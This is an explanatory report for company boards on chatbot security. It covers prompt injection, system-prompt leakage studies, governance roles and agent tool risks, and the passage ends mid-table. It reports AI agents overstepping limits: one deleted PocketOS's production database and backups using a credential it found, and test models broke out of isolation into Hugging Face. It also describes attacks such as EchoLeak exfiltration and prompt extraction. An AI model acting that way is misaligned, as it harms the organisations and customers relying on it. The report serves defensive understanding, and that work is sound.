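# Explaining chatbot security risk to boards, and who answers when a chatbot fails

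## Background: how company chatbots work and who oversees their risks

A company chatbot is a program that answers customers or staff in ordinary language on the company's behalf. Most now run on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text and responds to input with text and sometimes actions. Two kinds of failure matter here. A chatbot can reveal instructions and background text that the company meant to keep hidden, or it can produce a harmful command that a person follows or the chatbot runs itself.

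The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of protecting the company's data and systems, has to explain these failures to board members, many of whom have no background in the subject. Chatbots are hard to explain because several firms supply the parts and the best-known attack has no complete fix. The easiest way to explain one is to follow a single message through the system.

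### One message, from question to reply

Suppose a customer tells an online furniture shop's chatbot that a sofa arrived with a broken leg and asks for a refund. The message goes first to an application, the ordinary software that surrounds the model. The shop may have built the application or may rent it from a vendor of customer-service tools.

The application combines the customer's message with other text before sending it to the model. The system prompt comes first and contains standing instructions that set the chatbot's name, tone, permitted subjects and refund rules. The shop writes these instructions, often from the vendor's template, and the vendor may add its own. Customers normally don't see the system prompt. The earlier turns of the conversation follow it, and the customer's new message comes last.

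The application also searches the shop's files for passages relevant to the question, such as the returns policy and the sofa's warranty, and pastes them into the same text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It lets the model answer from current documents instead of what it learnt in training. The shop supplies the files, but other people wrote some of them, including manufacturers' manuals, product reviews, emails and files that customers attached.

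The finished text goes to the model. A model provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains the model and usually runs it on its own or a cloud company's machines, although companies can download some models and run them themselves. Under the usual arrangement, the shop can choose a version, adjust a few settings and write better instructions, but it cannot correct a fault in the model itself.

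The model doesn't always return a reply. If the shop has connected tools to the chatbot, the model may instead request to use one, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. The model has no direct access to the order database. The application carries out the request with whatever permissions the shop has granted, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The vendor commonly supplies the connectors, while the shop owns the accounts behind them and decides what the chatbot may do there. An LLM application that can act in this way is called an agent, and it may repeat this process several times before the customer sees a reply.

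Guardrails are filters that check text and block some of it. They can screen the customer's message, the tool request, and the draft reply. Providers build in some guardrails, vendors sell others, and the shop can add its own rules. Some guardrails are language models that check whether text looks dangerous, so they make mistakes too. If the draft passes, the application shows it to the customer under the shop's name.

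Regulators and lawyers often call the company that makes the model the provider and the company that uses it in its own business the deployer. Here, the deployer is the shop. With a software vendor in between, any of the three can cause a bad reply, and so can an outsider whose text ended up in the shop's files.

### Why companies can reduce prompt injection but cannot patch it

Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow someone else's instructions instead of the company's. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types the text into the chat, from indirect injection, where the attacker hides it in a web page, document, email or support ticket that the model later reads. At the furniture shop, an attacker could hide the text in a product review without ever opening the chat window.

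The weakness comes from the way a model handles its input. It breaks the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts which token is likeliest to come next. *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a guide by the software vendor Respan, lists the system prompt, the user's message, retrieved documents, tool results and the conversation so far as arriving in one stream, with no enforced boundary between them. Providers do mark where the system prompt ends and train their models to give it more weight. Models therefore have a strong tendency to favor the system prompt, but an attacker can sometimes overcome it.

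Security staff often liken prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack nearly 30 years old in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against the comparison in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the customer's entry to the database separately, so the database never reads the entry as a command. An LLM can't make that separation, because it only predicts the next token.

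Researchers are working on partial defences: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise genuine instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, and marking which text is data. David C objects that these all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. They are still worth having because they lower the odds of a successful attack. Filters that look for known attack phrases are unlikely to work well, since an attacker can reword without limit, and David C warns buyers about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

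David C would rather describe an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix this flaw, but David C argues that they cannot fully fix it in an LLM. The worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the LLM's tools, so the furniture shop's chatbot becomes much more dangerous once it can pay refunds. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests, an LLM may not suit the job.

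This is an expert's judgement, and David C hedges it, writing of a "good chance" that no full fix will come. The newest guidance, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), is consistent with his view. OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses. In August 2026 it advised companies to design the surrounding system on the assumption that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP also ranked prompt injection first among LLM risks for the third time running, but acknowledged that it would not make the top ten if risks were ranked by recorded incidents alone.

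OWASP says fewer clear cases of prompt injection reach public databases because companies work hard to prevent it. That may be right, but there would also be few recorded cases if few attackers had tried or if victims had not noticed, and an incident count can't show which explanation is correct. When directors hear prompt injection called "the number one risk," the ranking reflects how worried practitioners are, not how often the attack succeeds.

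### OWASP's list and NIST's framework

Boards will see these problems described in the terms of two public documents. The first, OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, ranks security weaknesses. OWASP (2026) drew on hundreds of experts and thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, weak points in the supply chain, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption (use that runs up costs or blocks the service), misinformation, hidden context exposure, flaws in how retrieval systems store and search text, and improper output handling (passing on what the model writes without checking it). Leaked instructions fall under hidden context exposure. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that this category was renamed from "system prompt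 leakage" because it now covers any background text an attacker can read back. Harmful commands fall mostly under excessive agency, which means giving the model more tools, permissions or freedom than the job needs. That category rose from sixth place to third, and OWASP keeps a separate list for autonomous agents. The second document, the AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*, 2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is broader. It is voluntary, applies to any kind of AI, and sorts the work into four functions: govern (set policy and roles), map (establish what the system is for and what could go wrong), measure and manage. NIST is now revising it. NIST has also issued a preliminary draft of a companion profile on AI and cybersecurity. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* raises the possibility that regulators will treat that profile, though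 voluntary, as a benchmark for diligence.

### Who oversees and who manages

No product removes prompt injection, so some risk will remain after every control is in place. Specialists call this residual risk, and David C wants the people who own it to know about it. Somebody has to decide how much of it the company will accept.

The *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight*, published in its fifth edition in 2026 by the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) with the Internet Security Alliance, distinguishes the board's role from management's. The board oversees the company by questioning, approving and reviewing, while management, under the chief executive, runs it. Both deal with risk appetite, which NACD defines as the amount and types of risk the company will accept in pursuit of its objectives. NACD says this should be explicit and, where possible, expressed in money.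 For the furniture shop, a usable statement might be that the chatbot may refund up to £100 without a person's approval and that the company will bear up to £50,000 a year in wrongful refunds. A statement such as "We have a low appetite for AI risk" would be too vague to guide the people configuring the chatbot.

Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, small groups of directors with written charters. Cyber risk usually goes to the audit committee, which also oversees the accounts and internal controls, or to a risk or technology committee where one exists. A chatbot could plausibly fall under any of these committees, and so could end up overseen by none of them. NACD advises boards to specify in the charters how oversight is divided. In its 2025 surveys, 40 percent of 156 public company directors and 49 percent of 86 private company directors called it very or extremely important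 to improve how their boards assign cyber-risk oversight to committees. NACD also reports that few boards have made AI oversight part of their committees' duties.

The chief executive answers to the board for turning its risk appetite into controls, budgets and procedures. The CISO advises on how an attacker could misuse the chatbot and usually runs many of the defences. The general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, handles the contracts with the vendor and provider and the legal consequences of an incident. NACD wants both the CISO and the general counsel to report directly to the board on the top cyber risks, so that bad news does not have to pass through executives it might embarrass. Some companies also have a chief AI officer, who typically decides which models and uses to allow. The post is new, and its duties vary so much between companies that a board should ask what they are before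 relying on it.

Every chatbot has, or should have, a business owner, who heads the unit that wanted it, pays for it and benefits from it. In the shop's case, this is probably the head of customer service. The business owner may be the most important person in overseeing the chatbot's risks, but is the one boards hear from least. The CISO can estimate how a refund tool might go wrong, but the owner is the person placed to judge whether the tool is worth that risk to the business, within the limits the board has approved.

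The responsible person does the work, and the accountable person has the final say and answers for the result, though people often use the two words interchangeably. When an engineer at the software vendor lowers the chatbot's refund limit, the engineer is responsible for making the change correctly, and the head of customer service is accountable for the limit. Several people can share responsibility for a task, but companies usually name one accountable person, because if two people have the final say, each may assume the other is watching. When a company hires a vendor to do the work, accountability stays inside the company. The board is accountable to shareholders and others with a stake in the company for how well it oversees, and this accountability carries legal duties.

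### The three lines

Directors depend on management for nearly everything they know about a chatbot. The three lines model is the best-known scheme for checking what management tells them. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international body for internal auditors, introduced it in 2013 as the "three lines of defense", revised it in 2020 and replaced it with a new version on 8 July 2026. The IIA names the board as the new version's primary audience in its *Statements of Position*. Doug Mims (2026) confirms in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is unchanged.

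The first line is the management that owns a risk and designs and operates the controls on it. At the shop, that means the head of customer service and the staff who run the chatbot. The second line is specialists, in areas such as risk, compliance or privacy, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which makes no management decisions, reports to the board, and gives an independent opinion on whether the controls work.

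The CISO's role does not fit neatly into either the first or the second line. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, a commentary on the 2026 text, Norman Marks points out that information security teams design and operate controls, which is first-line work, and also advise and challenge everyone else, which is second-line work. In its 2020 version, the IIA allowed one person to hold both roles but said that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines. So when a CISO who chose the guardrail tells the board that it works, the board is hearing management's account of its own work, though that account may well be accurate.

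Internal audit can give an independent account only if it has not been responsible for the work it reviews. Under the 2020 text, auditors decline to give assurance on activities for which they are, or recently were, responsible. An audit team that helps write the chatbot's refund limits this year therefore cannot give assurance on them soon afterwards.

Marks doubts that the model is still of much use and asks what board decision it changes. Marks also argues that the 2026 definition of the second line is so wide that it could include finance, quality assurance and even senior management. That criticism is fair, but for a chatbot the model does change one decision, which is whose word the board accepts that the limits hold. It gives directors grounds to ask for evidence from someone who neither runs the chatbot nor picked its controls. A board whose company has no internal audit function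 would have to buy that evidence from outside.

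## What a leaked system prompt exposes

The harm from a leaked system prompt depends on what the company wrote in it. Some prompts contain little more than a name and a tone of voice, while others contain information that could let a stranger into the company's databases. A board needs to know what a leaked prompt contained before it can judge the damage.

### What companies write in system prompts

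Much of what outsiders know about system prompts comes from leaks. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) studied 407 prompts from 62 vendors, drawn from four public collections. Outsiders had extracted or reconstructed all but 31 of them. A simple program classified the text by paragraph, assigning 58 percent of the words to instructions for using tools, 12 percent to formatting and style, and 5 percent to safety rules. These shares are rough, because the program classified only 35 of 48 test paragraphs correctly. The researchers conclude that a system prompt resembles a configuration file more than a statement of the company's values.

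A scanning tool flagged four of the 407 files for possible passwords or similar credentials, but a manual check found only instructions about handling credentials. That is reassuring about the products in the collection, but because they come mostly from AI and software companies, it is weak evidence about a retailer whose contractor built a chatbot in a fortnight.

The application usually adds customer data during the conversation rather than in the system prompt, but the model can reveal that data just as it can reveal the prompt.

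### Four kinds of leak

The table sorts leaks by consequence, with examples from the furniture shop.

| What leaks | Example | What a stranger gains | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | The chatbot's name, tone and permitted subjects | Almost nothing, since the replies already show most of it | Nothing urgent |
| Embarrassing or commercially useful rules | "Offer store credit before mentioning a refund" | A news story, a bargaining position or wording to copy | Defends the rule or changes it |
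| A map for further attacks | Names of tools, staff roles, the refund limit | A better idea of what to try next | Checks that software outside the model enforces each limit |
| Secrets that give access | A database password, another customer's address | A way in, or the data itself | Changes the password, looks for signs of use, considers whether it has a data breach |

One leak can contain all four, and the company should rate it by the most damaging item exposed. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) illustrates this with a string of 16 random characters. If the string has no use and the prompt just tells the model to protect it, a leak shows only that the model disobeyed. If the string is an API key, a password that one program uses to call another, whoever finds it can run up charges on the owner's account. If it gives access to the customer database,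 the company may have a data breach.

The hardest leaks to grade are those that reveal which tools an assistant has, which roles it recognises and what it will refuse. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) describes attackers who first find out these details and then design an attack to fit. Meiri works for Akamai, which examined more than 170 real assistants and found that one may resist a direct request for sensitive data while still revealing its tools and limits. The account is plausible, but Meiri gives no count of attacks that began this way, and Akamai is about to sell a detector for this sort of probing.

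### Why OWASP tells companies not to rely on secrecy

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises against treating a system prompt as a secret, because a patient user can work out many of its rules from the chatbot's replies without seeing the wording. It also advises against using the prompt as a security control, because prompt injection can override it. OWASP therefore attributes the real risk to design mistakes behind the leak, such as storing a password in the prompt. Another is letting the model decide who is an administrator, which can allow a user who has read the prompt to gain an administrator's powers.

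OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose system prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and warns that attackers who learn the figure could get round it. They could do so only if the prompt alone enforces the limit. If the bank's payment system rejects anything over $5,000, the bank loses little when customers learn the number.

The 2026 edition, which widened the entry to all hidden context, keeps the same position. It tells designers to assume that "hidden context is discoverable", according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti. The edition treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, and grades it from "informational" to "critical", where the leak helps an attacker run programs on the company's systems or take data in bulk.

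Some researchers put a higher value on the text itself. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes prompts as developers' assets, which may contain compliance rules, brand tone and the logic for handling different requests. On this view, a leak makes a company less distinctive and its brand easier to impersonate. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) also treats the protected parts of a prompt as sensitive assets, and counts a close paraphrase as a leak along with a verbatim copy. This view has some merit, because if a shop has spent a year learning which wording calms angry customers, a competitor would like to have that wording.

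The evidence that competitors benefit from leaks is thin, though. Patsakis and colleagues compared prompts across vendors and found the heaviest copying in a few coding assistants. Some of it involved Cline, which has a public open-source offshoot, so that text could be reused without a leak. They also found that browser assistants from Anthropic and Perplexity share up to 40 percent of their five-word sequences, but the wording alone can't show whether either company copied the other. Leaked text also goes out of date. Anthropic publishes some of its prompts, which now run to about 3,000 words, and it added or removed about 1,300 words on average from one Sonnet release to the next.

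Even a valuable prompt is hard to keep hidden, so the business-logic argument is a reason to move the valuable part out of the prompt. If the shop has a clever discount formula, ordinary software can apply it and pass the model only the resulting price. The instructions on tone must stay because the model needs them to write, so the shop has to accept that a rival may read them.

### How often outsiders can extract a prompt

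The largest test on chatbots in actual use covers custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and files and publish in OpenAI's store. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) drew a random 5 percent sample from a list of 349,000 and ran automated attacks on the 14,904 they could still reach. About 92 percent disclosed their instructions. This is a good estimate for the store because the sample was random, but anyone can publish a custom GPT, and many builders presumably had no reason to protect their instructions.

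Popular GPTs did only a little better. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, attacked top-ranked GPTs and succeeded against more than 80 percent. Where builders had added their own tools or files, the attacks recovered the contents every time. They then rebuilt some of these GPTs with protective wording in the instructions, which helped.

It is unclear how much it helps to tell a chatbot not to reveal its system prompt. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models system prompts, tried to extract them, and scored how closely the extracted text matched the originals in meaning. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average score by 6 percent, though one Claude model's score rose slightly. A much longer instruction that described the known types of attack lowered the average by 18 percent.

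Directors may see another figure from that study, a 100 percent success rate across 41 commercial models. Success meant that repeated attempts produced similar answers, which shows consistency but not accuracy. Only xAI's Grok returned actual prompt text. For 68 percent of the models, the researchers recovered only a basic identity and general principles about being helpful and harmless, which would fit almost any chatbot.

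The test by Serpa and colleagues is the most recent, and its result is easier to interpret because each model either revealed an exact code or did not. They took 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many providers' models, and fixed the list on 6 October 2026. Each model's prompt contained a random 16-character code and a firm order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to obtain the code. Seventeen models could not take part, for instance because they produced only audio. Of the remaining 346, 296 (86 percent) revealed the code at least once.

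The 50 that held are mostly recent models from the big providers, among them Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the last phase of attacks, more than 2,700 conversations with the most resistant models yielded only one code. The slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both revealed their codes. Newer releases aren't always more resistant, since GPT-5 held and the later GPT-5.1 did not. A CISO should therefore ask the vendor exactly which model answers the company's customers, and ask again whenever the vendor changes it.

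Serpa and colleagues caution that a model that resisted their attacks may still fail against one they did not try, and that a model that revealed a meaningless code might protect a credit card number better. Real deployments also differ from the test. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that longer and more structured prompts are harder to extract, which should favour companies with elaborate instructions, although a thief who wants a password needs only the line that contains it.

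A chatbot that refuses to reveal a secret can still leak information about it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number, yet the researchers' software still found traces of it in other replies. A company therefore learns very little about whether its system prompt is safe by asking the chatbot for it and getting a refusal.

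### Three leaks and what followed

Zheng and colleagues obtained the whole system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which ran to 6,973 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. They then obtained the prompts of its helper agents. The text included a rule that the agent which explores files must never change them, a list of commands to avoid, and a policy on which security work to assist. In the table's terms, this text was a map. Zheng and colleagues argue that such a map helps an attacker plan, but they describe no harm to Anthropic or its customers from this disclosure. Other outsiders had already recovered the same kind of text by taking apart Anthropic's distributed software, and the two versions of one helper's prompt matched closely. Safety depends on whether anything besides the written rule stops the exploring agent from changing files, and if nothing does, the design was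 already weak before anyone read the prompt.

Anthropic's chat products are a different case because the company publishes their core instructions itself. Patsakis and colleagues compared five of the published prompts with leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged about 3,100 words and the leaked ones about 20,200. Safety rules made up 35 percent of the published text but 9 percent of the leaked text, which was mostly instructions for tools. In four of the five pairs, the leaked file contained between 76 and 94 percent of the published wording, with tool instructions added around it, so a headline that presented the difference as concealment could mislead. The fifth pair overlapped by only 38 percent, and nobody has confirmed that the leaked files are complete or unaltered. The study records no damage from these leaks. They had less to expose because Anthropic had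 already published the part that critics would most want to read.

Serpa and colleagues recount how researchers in 2023 attacked 36 commercial LLM applications, including the note-taking service Notion, and found 31 of them vulnerable. The researchers could take the applications' hidden prompts and use the underlying models without restriction, presumably at the vendors' expense. Ten vendors confirmed the faults. A competitor could have copied the prompts, but the free use was the more direct loss, and limits on use would have reduced it whether or not the prompts leaked.

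### Explaining a leak to a director

Suppose that the furniture shop's system prompt appears on a public forum. The worst way to tell a director is "our AI was hacked." Nobody broke into anything, and a director who hears "hacked" will think of stolen customer records. "It was only the prompt" is not much better, because it asks the director to trust that the contents were harmless. A useful account would run something like this:

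> On Monday someone got our customer-service chatbot to display its instructions and posted them online. The post matches our own copy. It includes the chatbot's tone, our returns policy, the names of its two tools (order lookup and refunds) and the £100 limit below which it pays refunds without asking a member of staff. It contains no customer data or passwords. The limit matters most because people now know that a claim for £95 will go through without a human check, and we expect some false claims. Our payment software enforces the limit, so knowing it does not let anyone claim more. Since Monday evening, staff have checked every refund between £70 and £100, which takes about ten hours a week. The head of customer service will decide by Friday whether to continue. We have removed the limit from the instructions, and we assume that the new version will leak too.

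From this account, the director learns what the leaked prompt contained, what it makes possible and who makes the next decision. The director also learns that the leak takes up staff time and may lead to some wrongful refunds.

If the prompt had contained the password to the order database, the CISO would have to tell the director that first. The director would also need to know when the company changed the password and whether the database's records show that anyone used it before then. If the records are too poor to tell, the CISO should say so, because the company cannot rule out that someone has copied its customers' data.

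## What an unsafe command can do

An unsafe command is an instruction that does harm when a person or program carries it out. It can delete a company's records, send them to a stranger, pay out money or take a service offline. The chatbot may tell a person to do something harmful, another program may act on the chatbot's output without checking it, or the chatbot may act itself through a tool the company has connected.

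An unsafe command usually comes from text an attacker injected or from a mistake by the model. A company can make both rarer but cannot rule them out. But it controls the chatbot's permissions, which determine how much damage a bad command can do.

### Advice that a person follows

Suppose a warehouse worker asks the furniture shop's staff assistant why the stock system is running slowly, and the assistant recommends a command that erases the stock records. The model may be wrong, or it may be repeating a line that an attacker planted in a support page. Either way, the worker runs the command, so the damage is limited by the worker's access. The stock system would reject the command from an account that can only read records, but would run it from an administrator's account. That is a reason to worry about the assistants that technical staff use, even if customers never see them.

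A company has no permission system to control what customers do on a chatbot's advice. If the chatbot tells someone to prise open the pressurised cylinder in an office chair, the only safeguards are the quality of the advice and the customer's good sense.

OWASP covers bad advice mainly under misinformation, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as wrong or unsupported output that seems "credible enough to influence a human decision" or an automated process. For example, according to OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, a model may recommend a software package that does not exist, and a developer who looks for it may download malware.

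Misinformation is one of the most common categories in the incident records that OWASP used for its 2026 list, although practitioners did not rank it highly. The security vendor ReversingLabs reports that OWASP collected 7,714 records from public databases and found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them. Because the category covers every sort of confident error, its size doesn't show how often people follow a chatbot's harmful instructions. Public accounts of a named company losing data this way are hard to find, perhaps partly because the company's own records show an employee typing the command but not the assistant that suggested it.

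### Output that another program runs

OWASP uses the term "improper output handling" for passing a model's output to other software without checking or cleaning it enough first. Programmers know to distrust what customers type into a web form, but they may forget to distrust a model's output, even though anyone who can influence the model's input can influence its output too. OWASP compares this to giving users indirect access to functions beyond the chat window.

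One of its examples is an application that turns plain-English questions into database queries. A user asks for a query that deletes every table, the model writes it, and the application runs it. The model did what the user asked and there was no injection attack, so a better model would not necessarily have helped. In another example, a chatbot's reply goes straight to an add-on that also has administrative functions, and the add-on shuts down for maintenance, causing an unintended outage.

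OWASP recommends treating the model like any other user and checking whatever it sends. Parameterised queries are no help inside a model, but they still work in the software that receives its output if a programmer wrote the query and the model supplies only a value, such as an order number. If the model writes the whole query, that protection is lost, and the company has to connect through a database account that cannot delete anything.

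In 2026 OWASP moved improper output handling from fifth place to last in its top ten. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it fell because other risks had become more urgent, "not because output handling got safe."

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, which retrieves company information to use in its answers. Researchers at Aim Labs, a security research group, found that an outsider could send an employee a single email containing injected text and make Copilot's output carry whatever internal data it was working with out of the company. The employee did not have to click on anything. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack passed several safeguards, including a filter for injected instructions and a step that removes links from Copilot's replies. Aim Labs, quoted in TechRepublic's *First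 Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, objected that an email from an unprivileged outsider should have no path to privileged data.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the repair in May, and the researchers published on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The flaw's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 measures what an attacker could have done. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own side, so customers had nothing to install, and that Microsoft says attackers took no user data. Microsoft was probably in the best position to check, though it also had the most to gain from that answer. Customers depended on Microsoft for the repair, and most would not have known during those months that they needed one.

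### Tools and excessive agency

When a chatbot can take actions itself, the weakness to look for is excessive agency. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, regardless of what made the model malfunction. An attacker, a badly worded question or a poor model can all produce the same bad output, and the company's exposure depends on what the application can do with it.

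OWASP traces the problem to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, and the furniture shop could easily have all three. A tool has excessive functionality when it can do more than the job requires. For instance, the shop may want its chatbot to read product manuals but install a connector that can also edit and delete them. A tool has excessive permissions when it has more access to other systems than it needs, as when an order-lookup tool that needs one customer's orders uses an account that can read everyone's. An application has excessive autonomy when it takes serious actions without independent approval, such as deleting a customer's account because of one chat message.

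OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email. Its plugin can also send email, so an attacker can send a message that tricks the assistant into searching the inbox and forwarding sensitive information. The developer could prevent this with a plugin that only reads mail, a login that permits only reading, or a rule that the user must press "send". None of these depends on the model recognising the malicious email. OWASP also recommends logging the assistant's actions and limiting how many it can take in a given time, but says these measures only reduce the damage.

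### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its database without an attacker. Its founder, Jer Crane, says in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* that an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, needed only one request to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

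Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains that the agent was working in a staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live database, when it hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it itself. It used an API token that was meant for a limited function but in practice carried broad powers over PocketOS's systems at Railway. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* adds that the agent had found the token elsewhere in the system. Railway's software did not ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data, so a single request destroyed both.

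PocketOS's customers lost recent bookings and new signups, and some could not find records for people who had arrived to collect a car. The disruption lasted hours while staff rebuilt records by hand. Reports conflict on how much data PocketOS recovered. Techzine says the latest restore point was months old and PocketOS could not fully recover the data since then, and The Indian Express describes a partial restoration with large gaps. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* says the company recovered its data two days later. The other two reports may have been published earlier.

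Nearly all of this account comes from Crane, who had contacted lawyers and had reason to stress the suppliers' faults. Much of the coverage focused on the agent's written "confession" that it had guessed instead of checking. That text is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the model produced it afterwards in reply to a question. Details about the token and the backups are more useful for preventing a repeat. A narrower token would have blocked the deletion, a confirmation step might have, and a backup on a separate volume would have reduced the loss to an inconvenience. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing."

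### Password resets for strangers

In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support chatbot for customers, partly to help people who had lost access to their accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that users could ask the chatbot to email them a password-reset link for Instagram. Because of a bug, the system did not check that the email address matched the one on the account, so a stranger could supply a new address, receive the link and take over the account. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, kept intruders out of accounts that had it turned on.

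Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) dates the exposure from 17 April to 31 May. Meta reported 20,225 people affected in a filing listed in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Its letter to Nebraska calls its count for that state an upper bound, because some of the resets may have been genuine. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites a larger figure from The New York Times, which seems to include people who only had their username changed or briefly lost control of their profile. The intruders may have seen private messages, phone numbers and dates of birth. They also took over prominent accounts, including the dormant Obama White House page and the retailer Sephora's.

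On the day it found the problem, Meta switched off the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It then made every potentially affected account pass a security check before anyone could log in. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool, and began reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

Experts told Reuters that attackers had used prompt injection to talk the chatbot into the resets (Khaleej Times, *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, 2026). Meta says that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in separate code, a version it has an obvious reason to prefer while its AI spending is under scrutiny. In both accounts, no independent check confirmed who was asking. A working email check would have kept the link from an attacker even if the chatbot had been fooled. More generally, OWASP advises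 companies to let the receiving system, not the model, decide whether an action is allowed.

### How far a company can limit the damage

Neither PocketOS nor Meta had given its agent a payment tool, and the recent evidence on payments is experimental. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, and that nine bypassed policies set by users and raised their spending caps. The experiment doesn't measure how often thieves manage this in practice, but it suggests that a cap gives little protection if the agent can raise it. The furniture shop's refund limit is safer because the chatbot can't change it.

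Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and access software, told ReversingLabs that nobody can guarantee a model won't be fooled, but a company can set fixed rules for what a fooled model can reach. If the model can reach only one record instead of the whole database, Hayes said, the company has "turned a breach into a log entry." The argument suits FusionAuth's business, but it also fits what happened at PocketOS, where the token's permissions determined how much was lost.

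Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with part of this. He worries that companies will respond by adding approval steps everywhere, and points out that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it anew on every run. He would give agents more freedom to find and repair their own faults, with fast feedback when something breaks. This may work well where mistakes are easy to reverse. The PocketOS case counts against it, though, because the agent deleted the database while trying to repair a fault, and feedback was of little use once the backups were gone too.

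A company can also be wrong about what its agents can reach. OpenAI reported that, in July 2026, models it was testing for hacking ability bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Few customer-service chatbots have a similar set-up, but a CISO who says that a chatbot cannot reach a system should be able to say who has tested that claim.

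### Why a viral error is a weak guide to risk

Directors often first hear about these risks from a screenshot. In a well-known example that Reuters recalled after the Meta breach, someone tricked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into "selling" a Tahoe SUV at a price no dealer would accept. The story spread because it was funny, but it doesn't show how many ordinary conversations the chatbot handled properly, or whether it could create an order or only type the words. If it could only type, the dealership still had the car, though it faced embarrassment and perhaps a legal argument.

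Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season from a production server. Even if every detail is right, an alarming story like this doesn't show how likely the same thing is elsewhere. A board can still use it to prompt a check of whether any agent in its own company can write to a live server that holds the only copy of something valuable.

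*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the AI security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, so keeping attackers out would not remove the risk. The count doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident, and companies presumably keep many failures to themselves.

Viral stories can also lead companies to spend money in the wrong place. The easy response to a screenshot is to block the phrase that caused it, which leaves the chatbot's permissions unchanged. A screenshot of the fault at Meta would have looked dull, because it would have shown a support tool confirming that it would send an email.

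### What a director should ask

A director learns more from asking what the chatbot can reach, whether the company can undo what it does, and who can stop it. The CISO should answer separately for each tool, because the answers can differ widely within one chatbot. The furniture shop's might look like this:

| Tool | What it can reach | Can the shop undo it? | Who or what can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
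| Look up an order | The signed-in customer's orders | No, a stranger who has read an address still knows it | The order system refuses requests for other customers |
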